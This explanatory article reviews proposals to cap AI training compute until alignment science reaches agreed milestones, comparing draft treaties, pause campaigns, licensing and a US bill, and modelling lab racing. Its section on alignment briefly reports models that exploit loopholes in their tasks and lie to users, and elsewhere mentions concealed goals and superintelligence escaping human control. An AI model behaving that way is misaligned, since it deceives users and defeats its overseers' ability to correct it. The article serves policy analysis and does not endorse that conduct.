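# Limiting AI Training Compute Until Alignment Science Reaches Agreed Milestones

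## What it means to tie AI training limits to progress in the field

Several proposals would legally limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and raise the limit only after the science of making models safe has advanced by an agreed amount. The field as a whole would have to make that advance, so a company could not get a higher limit by showing that its own model was safe. The idea appears in draft treaties, research papers and campaign documents, but no government has enacted it so far.

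Most people who propose these limits fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on this basis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify halting the growth of AI capabilities, possibly for decades. A temporary halt needs a rule for when to end it, and progress in alignment science is the obvious candidate.

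### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

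Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would set their cap, would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at their rated speed. A developer could reach the same total with fewer chips over more weeks. For comparison, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

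The drafters are worried about capability, which is hard to measure, especially in a model that does not exist yet. Training compute is a usable substitute because of what researchers call scaling laws. As training compute grows, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, and lower error tends to come with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation takes few resources, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

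Training compute is still only a rough measure of danger, because some models trained with a great deal of it pose little danger and some small ones may pose a lot. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable models.

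For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as an initial filter to identify models for closer inspection, rather than as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but it may go ahead. A compute cap relies far more on its threshold, because nobody may cross it. Heim and Koessler do allow for precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided regulators can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. A cap that rises with scientific progress fits that description if the mechanism for raising it works.

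### Alignment

The science in question is mainly alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is difficult partly because an automated process, rather than a programmer, sets a model's hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of weights. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can install a particular goal in those weights. They cite models that exploit loopholes in their assigned tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and models that outsiders can easily trick into giving forbidden answers.

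This evidence shows that developers cannot yet reliably get the behaviour they want, though it does not prove that a much more capable model would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of the problem to appear only at capability levels where people could not recover from a failure. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment will be. That disagreement is one of the better reasons for tying a limit to progress, because nobody then has to guess how many years the work will take.

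### The rule in its simplest form

The rule begins with a cap, C1, and a field-wide milestone, M1. No developer may train a model with more than C1 operations. A certifying body, which might be a council, an agency or an expert panel, monitors progress in alignment science. When it declares that the field has reached M1, the cap rises to C2 for everyone. The cap stays at C2 until the body certifies M2, and the same process repeats for later milestones.

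Suppose, for example, that C1 is 10^24 FLOP, C2 is 10^25 FLOP, and M1 is a published method that reliably detects when a model is concealing its goals. The cap rises to 10^25 for every developer when researchers find such a method, whether that takes three years or twenty. If they never find one, the cap stays at 10^24.

The cap changes when a body certifies that a milestone has been met, whether or not it has. If the body overlooks real progress, it withholds useful AI from everyone, and if it certifies too early, it lets developers train models that nobody can control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects pressure in both directions. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the letter of a condition regardless of its purpose, and other actors might spend resources to keep the limit in place after safe development had become possible.

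Algorithmic progress may also require changes to the cap, regardless of milestones. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes that states meet at least once a year to review the cap, and expects them to lower it as developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Lowering the cap for this reason only keeps the permitted capability constant, whereas meeting a milestone is supposed to justify more capability because people now know how to handle it. An agreement could easily need both changes in the same year, and it would then be hard to tell from the new cap alone whether the parties had loosened or tightened the limit.

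Finke calls a condition that raises the cap once met a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement altogether a termination condition. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since a high enough cap no longer restrains anybody. That is true of the cap, but a relaxation also leaves the inspectors and chip registers in place, so the parties can enforce the next cap or go back to the old one, whereas after termination they would have to rebuild all that from nothing. Withdrawal differs from both because one state leaves, perhaps with no milestone reached, and the others remain bound. Finke advises designing an agreement so that it ends because it has served its purpose, not because a member has lost patience with it.

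### Other kinds of limit

Case-by-case licensing is the policy most similar to a milestone rule. Under licensing, a developer who wants to train a large model gives a regulator evidence about that model, and the regulator approves or refuses the run. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) calls this "gating critical experiments" and puts the burden of proof on the company, as nuclear regulators do with reactor builders. A milestone rule doesn't assess companies individually, so careful and careless ones face the same cap before M1 and the same higher cap afterwards. Allowing careless companies to train larger models is a concern, and in practice drafters tend to combine the two approaches. Miotti's treaty, for example, requires developers training models with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to show that they follow adequate safeguards, and prohibits training only above that range.

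A pause of fixed length ends on a set date, regardless of what researchers have learned by then. Its great advantage is that nobody can dispute when it ends. But as Finke notes, developers who expect the pause to lapse can spend it preparing to scale up. The pause may then end with larger training runs planned and no better understanding of how to control the resulting models.

Some authors want a permanent ban on certain levels of AI capability, with no condition for lifting it. A milestone rule has the same effect if nobody can reach the milestone. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) openly accepts this. It would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4 only if developers can guarantee safety, and it says that if alignment proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems.

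Another approach lets development continue until a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then halts it. Several AI companies have adopted voluntary policies of this kind, often called responsible scaling policies. A milestone rule instead holds growth back until there is evidence of progress in alignment science. Miotti objects that a capability trigger presumes safety until auditors prove otherwise, and that with extinction at stake the proof could come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would take far more intrusive monitoring.

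However, a limit triggered by a model's capabilities would stop dangerous models and leave large harmless ones alone. Finke thinks such limits might need no relaxation conditions, because they would capture the risk without a proxy. But nobody yet has a way of measuring capability that would stay reliable when developers want to pass the test.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", but a milestone rule is conditional in a different sense. Under the proposed treaty, government AI safety institutes would audit each model above a compute threshold, and states would pause a model's development if the institutes found its risk unacceptable. Under a milestone rule, the limit is already in force, and lifting it depends on the state of the science rather than on the risk of any one model.

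### Two meanings of "verification"

Verification means different things in treaties and in computer science. In a treaty, it means checking that the parties keep their promises, which is called compliance verification here. For a compute cap, this mostly means finding and watching chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scholefield and colleagues list other methods, including customs records, infrared imaging of data centres and short-notice inspections.

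In computer science, verification means establishing that a system has some property, ideally by mathematical proof. Finke describes a research agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers would extract the algorithm hidden in a model's weights and attach a machine-checkable proof that the algorithm meets a safety requirement. This kind of verification is independent of inspections that check compliance with a compute cap. A country could pass every inspection while running models that nobody understands, and a company could in principle prove a model safe even if it broke the cap to train it.

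The difference matters when someone proposes raising a cap once "verification" improves. Better compliance verification gives rivals more confidence that each is respecting the limit, whatever its level, and it may well be sensible to require that before changing the limit. But it doesn't show whether the larger models would behave well. Confirming that a milestone has been met is another task, and Finke suspects that the tools for it would have little in common with those for policing the cap.

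### From a six-month pause to draft treaties

The best-known early call for such a limit was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wrote that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, which sets a condition rather than a date. They endorsed an earlier suggestion by OpenAI that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of the compute they use. This is a form of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff proposed using training compute to define "more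 powerful than GPT-4" and conceded that the coordination they hoped for would take longer than six months.

Later proposals dropped the time limit but kept the condition. Miotti's treaty, first posted in November 2023, would let an international agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support for it. That November, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement with fifteen articles on thresholds, chips, inspections and enforcement. They also listed a few conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, but left the details open to debate. In July 2026 Finke reviewed the proposals and found that the mechanism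 for weakening or ending such an agreement had "received little attention". Finke thinks this is natural enough in early work, which had to set out the restrictions first, but reports that some people now see the lack of agreement about how to relax or end them as a barrier to getting a treaty at all.

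## Conditions for resuming in published treaties and pause plans

Most of the published plans set an exact compute limit or define the kind of AI they would ban, but cover the conditions for lifting the restrictions in only a sentence or two. Several mention progress in alignment science, but none defines a scientific result that would allow a higher compute cap.

### What the plans limit

Three draft treaties would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that would cost about a million dollars. One is the agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI. Another is an earlier version of it, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The third is Miotti's 2023 treaty.

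The two MIRI texts set the same compute thresholds. Developers could train models without permission below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about a week, but would need permission between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors from both the United States and China to be at the training site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The book's treaty is more lenient because it lets the developer go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

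Both texts also limit post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP. This limit is mainly for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

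The cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what developers were already using when MIRI proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI did not regard even the much larger frontier models of the time as dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also left room for algorithmic progress during the one or two years it expected to pass before any agreement took effect. MIRI admits that the cap is still a gamble, since that much compute might be enough for superintelligence.

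The cap includes a margin for uncertainty, so governments might one day have grounds to raise it that are unrelated to alignment. MIRI suggests that if a halt stopped progress in algorithms and data, researchers might be able to predict a model's capabilities from its training compute far better than they can now. They could then find that the danger starts well above 10^24 FLOP. Raising the cap on that basis would be reasonable, but it would not mean that anyone was closer to controlling a superintelligence.

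Raising the cap would not by itself restore normal AI development, because Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms to keep algorithmic progress from undermining the cap. Such an agreement therefore needs a rule for reopening research as well as one for raising the cap. A government could sensibly do one without the other, for example by allowing larger training runs that use only old techniques.

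Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI's proposal applies above 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap, and also to models with many parameters or with expected capabilities beyond GPT-4. They also describe a treaty by the campaigner Tolga Bilge under which only an international laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Some plans give no compute figure, including the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition for which the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures in October 2025.

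### What would have to happen first

Scher and colleagues come closest to describing a field-wide milestone. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research is a strong field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They also mention an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. They add that world leaders might first want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability.

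The track record and the consensus both concern the science as a whole, so no company could meet either condition by producing a good report on its own model. It is less clear how much a track record would prove, because researchers would have to build it on models no more capable than the agreement allows, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable ones. The controls on misuse and the global project are political achievements, and governments could put both in place without any progress in alignment science.

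These conditions also have no legal force. The paper that introduces the agreement says that conditions for lifting restrictions "may include" them, but they appear in none of the agreement's fifteen articles. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A government that ratified the text would accept an exact cap with no commitment about when to raise it. The version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 left the conditions unchanged.

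An appendix describes six stages the world might pass through, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the fifth, governments focus on the problems blocking safe superintelligence, including alignment. In the sixth, the world puts the solutions into practice. The appendix contains no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth, which is where a milestone would belong.

Scher and colleagues also recognise that the agreement could end without any scientific progress. If leaders suspected that a covert project was close to superintelligence, they would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A milestone rule is useful only while governments believe that all the others are keeping to the cap.

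Some people who favour pacing, the approach of plans such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. The agreement's defenders reply that the governing body could decide whether to resume once researchers start producing credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular system is safe. They think anything more specific would be guesswork, and that people at the time will know far more than today's drafters. This is a fair defence, but it gives up on agreeing a milestone in advance. A safety case usually concerns one system, so a governing body that judged safety cases as they arrived would be doing something much closer to case-by-case licensing.

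The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website contains even less about resuming. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change, but no article describes such a change. Its only provision for alignment research allows states to make voluntary contributions to it. Like the later agreement, the treaty has unlimited duration.

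The much shorter Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus, which MIRI's paper only suggests. But the statement sets no compute cap that could be raised once consensus is reached, and it doesn't say who would decide whether consensus exists.

The Statement's requirement of strong public support is a separate condition. The prohibition would stay if most voters opposed superintelligence, even if every expert agreed that it was safe. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice, but they do not list public support among the conditions for ending it.

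Miotti's treaty is the only one of the three drafts with a scientific condition in its articles. Article VI would let an international agency lift the cap given "compelling evidence" of what the agency itself can do. Advances by outside alignment researchers could help meet this condition, but only if the agency could apply them. The agency could also, in principle, meet it with methods that nobody else had seen.

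Even then, the treaty would not clearly permit superintelligence. Article II bans training above the cap and separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they take. The condition in Article VI applies only to the cap, so an agency with excellent evidence could lift the cap and the other ban would remain. Negotiators could fix this with one more sentence. It looks like an oversight, because under the preamble such systems would become acceptable once the international community is confident that people can control them and has the necessary governance in place.

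Other proposals tie resumption to progress more loosely. A 2024 plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would prohibit AI development above an "unacceptable" level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". The condition includes no compute cap and does not define "adequate". PauseAI demands guaranteed safety, mostly from whoever wants to train the model. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build stable international institutions. Researchers would then develop the scientific foundations for more powerful AI under human control. The plan treats that science as a later phase of work, not as a trigger for raising a cap.

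### Who would decide

Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could change the cap, but either the United States or China, the initial members of the Executive Council, could veto the change. The drafters gave these two countries control because they lead the world in AI and no agreement would work without them. The drafters expect the council might later admit other countries. They also think requiring consensus protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits.

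Most of the evidence the technical body would collect is poorly suited to judging whether an alignment milestone has been met. Under Article XIII, the body could test models that developers had trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the thresholds needed revision. These tests are mainly meant to show how much capability a given amount of compute now produces and whether models are becoming dangerous in particular fields. The results would be good evidence for lowering the cap, and sometimes for raising it, but would reveal little about whether anyone could align a much more capable system. None of the technical body's seven initial divisions is responsible for assessing alignment research, though the body's director could create a division to do so.

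The treaty on If Anyone Builds It would spread the power to change the cap much more widely. Its council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect. If the council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could raise the cap for the whole world, even if the United States and China both objected.

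By contrast, exempting a single project from the cap requires approval from two-thirds of the council, so it could be harder to let one hospital consortium train a large medical model than to raise the limit for everyone. The drafters may not have intended this, and they stress that they are not experts in international law. A large enough increase might also count as a fundamental revision, which requires an amendment that any party to the treaty can block. In the later agreement, the members of the Executive Council can amend the text by themselves.

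Miotti's treaty leaves the decision on whether to resume to an agency that the treaty does not create. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to set it up. Until then, they would review the cap at their yearly conference, but the treaty gives them no condition to apply. The agency would research powerful AI, gather the evidence that such AI was safe, and then judge whether that evidence was compelling. This is a serious weakness, because an organisation that has spent years trying to build powerful AI is poorly placed to decide against building it.

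A state that thought the science was ready but couldn't persuade the others would have little to gain by leaving either of MIRI's agreements. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or attack its data centres.

### Exempting an international project

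An agreement can also exempt someone from the cap while it is still in force. In *Taking control*, Miotti proposes banning training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except inside one international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe it as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it and share the benefits. It would work in closed facilities on an isolated network and study how to control powerful systems. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium this requires.

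Critics see the exemption as a contradiction. The argument for a cap is that nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build very capable AI safely. If a system escapes its developers' control, it makes no difference whether they were a company, an army or a consortium. If the cap is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own, and if exceeding it could be dangerous, MAGIC should not do so either. The critics also think people would accept a limit without exceptions more readily than one that a favoured group may cross.

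Miotti's proposal offers a partial answer. Before MAGIC could build powerful AI, its researchers and world leaders would need compelling affirmative evidence that they could do it safely. Unlike a company in a race, MAGIC could wait for that evidence because no rival could legally overtake it. But some of the evidence might come only from experiments with models above the cap. In that case, MAGIC would have to take some of the risk before it could show that the risk was acceptable.

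The critics' argument also assumes a sharp line between safe and dangerous amounts of compute. MIRI set its cap low because nobody knows where that line is. Developers have already trained many models above 10^24 FLOP without a catastrophe. A supervised project could probably go some way past the cap at little risk, whereas companies with the same permission would soon be racing each other. The objection becomes much stronger once the project starts building systems more capable than any that already exist. Bilge's treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, addresses this by exempting the international laboratory from some restrictions but not from the outer limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

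Scher and colleagues exempt no institution permanently, but their technical body could authorise runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. They also suggest a monitored global project as a condition for lifting the restrictions, which would bring back something like MAGIC at the end of the halt. If that project were then the only one allowed to train larger models, the cap would remain in place for everyone else.

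### Pauses that end without a scientific advance

Under the "conditional" treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, a pause depends on a test of each model rather than on a milestone. The audits would also cover the developer's information security and corporate governance, so a developer might get a pause lifted by fixing its security, even if nobody had made progress on alignment. A developer whose model passed would never have to stop.

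This arrangement relies heavily on the tests, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model without the skills to pass a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Such tests can therefore clear weak models fairly well, but they are much less useful for deciding when to let a capable model continue, which is the decision that would end a pause.

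Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress could meet these conditions in a year or so by funding and staffing the agency, even if alignment research made no progress. It could also prolong the pause indefinitely by underfunding the agency.

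People could agree more easily on whether this condition had been met than on whether the scientific ones had, because they could largely settle it by checking whether the agency has staff and published rules. The rules could include a milestone for alignment science, though the bill's summary does not require one. The summary provides for a board of independent experts to advise the agency but gives the board no power to decide when the pause ends. The system after the pause, with regulators reviewing individual models, would most likely resemble case-by-case licensing.

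The same bill would ban superintelligence outright, with no condition for ending the ban. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly, as any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues set a far higher bar, an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The breadth of the bill's definition matters more because the ban has no end condition. Even if researchers completely solved alignment, American developers would still need a new law before they could build such systems, and the agency would have to supervise the destruction of any that existed.

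### The plans compared

None of these plans contains a true field-wide milestone. MIRI's agreement and the Statement on Superintelligence both refer to the state of the science, but MIRI's conditions are undefined and optional, and the Statement has no cap. Miotti's condition would lift a cap and is part of the treaty text, but it depends on one agency's abilities. The other plans in the table either give no conditions for resuming or base them on something other than progress in the field.

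| Plan | What it limits | What would lift the limit | Who decides | Field-wide milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23, and some AI research | Possibly a record of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project | A technical body, with a veto for the United States and for China | Only a gesture: undefined, and outside the articles |
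| If Anyone Builds It | The same | No condition given | A majority of a 15-member council for the cap; all parties for amendments | No |
| Miotti, treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; separately, human-level AI and superintelligence | For the cap, "compelling evidence" that an agency can build such AI safely; for the separate ban, nothing | An international agency that the parties have yet to negotiate | Only a gesture: it concerns one agency |
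| Miotti, *Taking control* | Training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC | Affirmative evidence that MAGIC can build powerful AI safely | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders | Only a gesture: it concerns one project |
| PauseAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP or beyond GPT-4's level | A guarantee of safety | An international AI safety agency | No: mainly a test of each model |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, with no compute figure | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | Only a gesture: field-wide, but undefined and without a cap |
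| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a compute threshold that fail an audit | An acceptable level of risk in the model concerned | A network of AI safety institutes | No: a test of each model |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI, for a time; superintelligence, without end | For the pause, a working regulator with rules and model reviews; for the ban, nothing | The new regulator, by completing its rules; Congress for the ban | No |

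## Why judge the field instead of each developer

Most of these plans judge one model or one institution at a time, so a developer with good evidence can go ahead without waiting for the rest. Anyone who wants to judge the whole field has to explain what case-by-case licensing would get wrong.

### Whether a regulator could trust the evidence

Licensing each developer separately depends on a test that reliably catches dangerous models. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten developers apply to train larger models, that two of the ten models would be dangerous, and that the regulator's test misses 40% of dangerous models. If the two results are independent, the test catches both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one gets through 64% of the time. If the test missed only 1%, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

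This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. If both dangerous models had the same hidden flaw, the test might miss both or neither, and the chance of letting at least one through would fall to 40%. Repeated testing would raise the chance. If ten similar developers applied every year, the weaker test would have about a 95% chance of letting through at least one dangerous model within three years, and the better test about 6%.

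Nobody knows how often alignment tests miss a misaligned model. Developers have more experience testing capabilities, which should be easier, and even those results are often unclear. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the level of risk unclear. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

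Applicants may not be candid about bad results, either. Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, a model that reached certain capability thresholds would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company itself believes this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A developer applying for a licence would have much the same incentive.

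A strict regulator could refuse every application until the tests improved. That would amount to a compute cap, but the regulator would have to defend it against each company separately, often without being able to say what was wrong with that company's model. With a field-wide milestone, the regulator can state why companies must wait and what would end the wait. Still, this argument shows only that individual judgment is premature, and gives no reason to stop examining applicants once a good test exists.

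### Who pays for safety research

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily exclude anyone. A published method for detecting hidden goals in a model would qualify. One developer would pay for it and its rivals would also benefit, so each developer has reason to spend too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs, and concludes that developers probably undersupply it. That conclusion is an inference from economic theory, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

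Companies would underfund some safety work even if they could keep the results to themselves, because many of the harms fall on other people, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. But market incentives don't always lead companies to invest too little in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may underinvest in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model, but competition generally leads the product firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A developer also risks its reputation by releasing an unsafe model. Underfunding is therefore most likely in research that customers can't see, such as work on controlling models much more capable than today's.

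A field-wide milestone only partly solves this problem, because the higher cap is itself a public good. Suppose raising the cap would be worth $1 billion to each of ten developers, and the necessary research costs $3 billion. Together they would gain $10 billion, but none would spend $3 billion to gain $1 billion, and each would prefer the others to pay. Licensing gives each developer a stronger motive to do the research, since whoever does it gets the licence. It also gives developers a reason to keep their methods secret, because a rival could use them to qualify too.

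The milestone at least removes that reason for secrecy, and it gives the companies a common project. If all ten shared the cost in the example, each would pay $300 million for something worth $1 billion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. Any company could still decline to join and benefit from the higher cap, unless a government required developers to fund published safety research.

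### The penalty for being careful alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its models acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

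The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in earlier versions let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. Anthropic's explanation isn't disinterested, because it had a commercial interest in dropping a costly promise.

The new policy contains some better evidence for the argument. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It is more willing to hold back when doing so puts it at less of a disadvantage against its rivals. Many people at other companies describe the same pressure. By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face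 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, and said that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how large this pressure could be. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, while a lab that develops top-level AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. For labs acting together, the required reduction is r, the monthly discount rate. For a lab racing against others, it is

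Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the joint requirement is 0.25% and the racing requirement is about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that would be well worth it for the three labs together.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example and chooses the parameter κ so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The scenario is more useful for comparing policies, and in it one lab's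 restraint achieves much less than the same restraint by everyone. Making every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster.

Voluntary agreements may do little about this. On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as voluntary safety commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

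Companies might hold back without a law if they thought the danger was great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed a rising safety threshold. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, a firm does better to hold back even if its rival races. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Mutual restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

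Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the other country is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and you may well prefer to hold back too. In a situation like this, an enforceable cap mainly assures each side that the other will wait. But as Carlsmith says, a developer who doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever the others do, so a cap would have to force that developer to wait.

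These arguments support a limit that binds every developer, but licensing could also provide one. The case for a field-wide milestone again depends on the quality of the tests. If the tests are poor, a careless developer can get a licence on thin evidence while a careful one is still checking its model, so careful developers are still at a disadvantage. Good tests would remove that disadvantage by requiring both to check their models properly.

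### Objections to a shared condition

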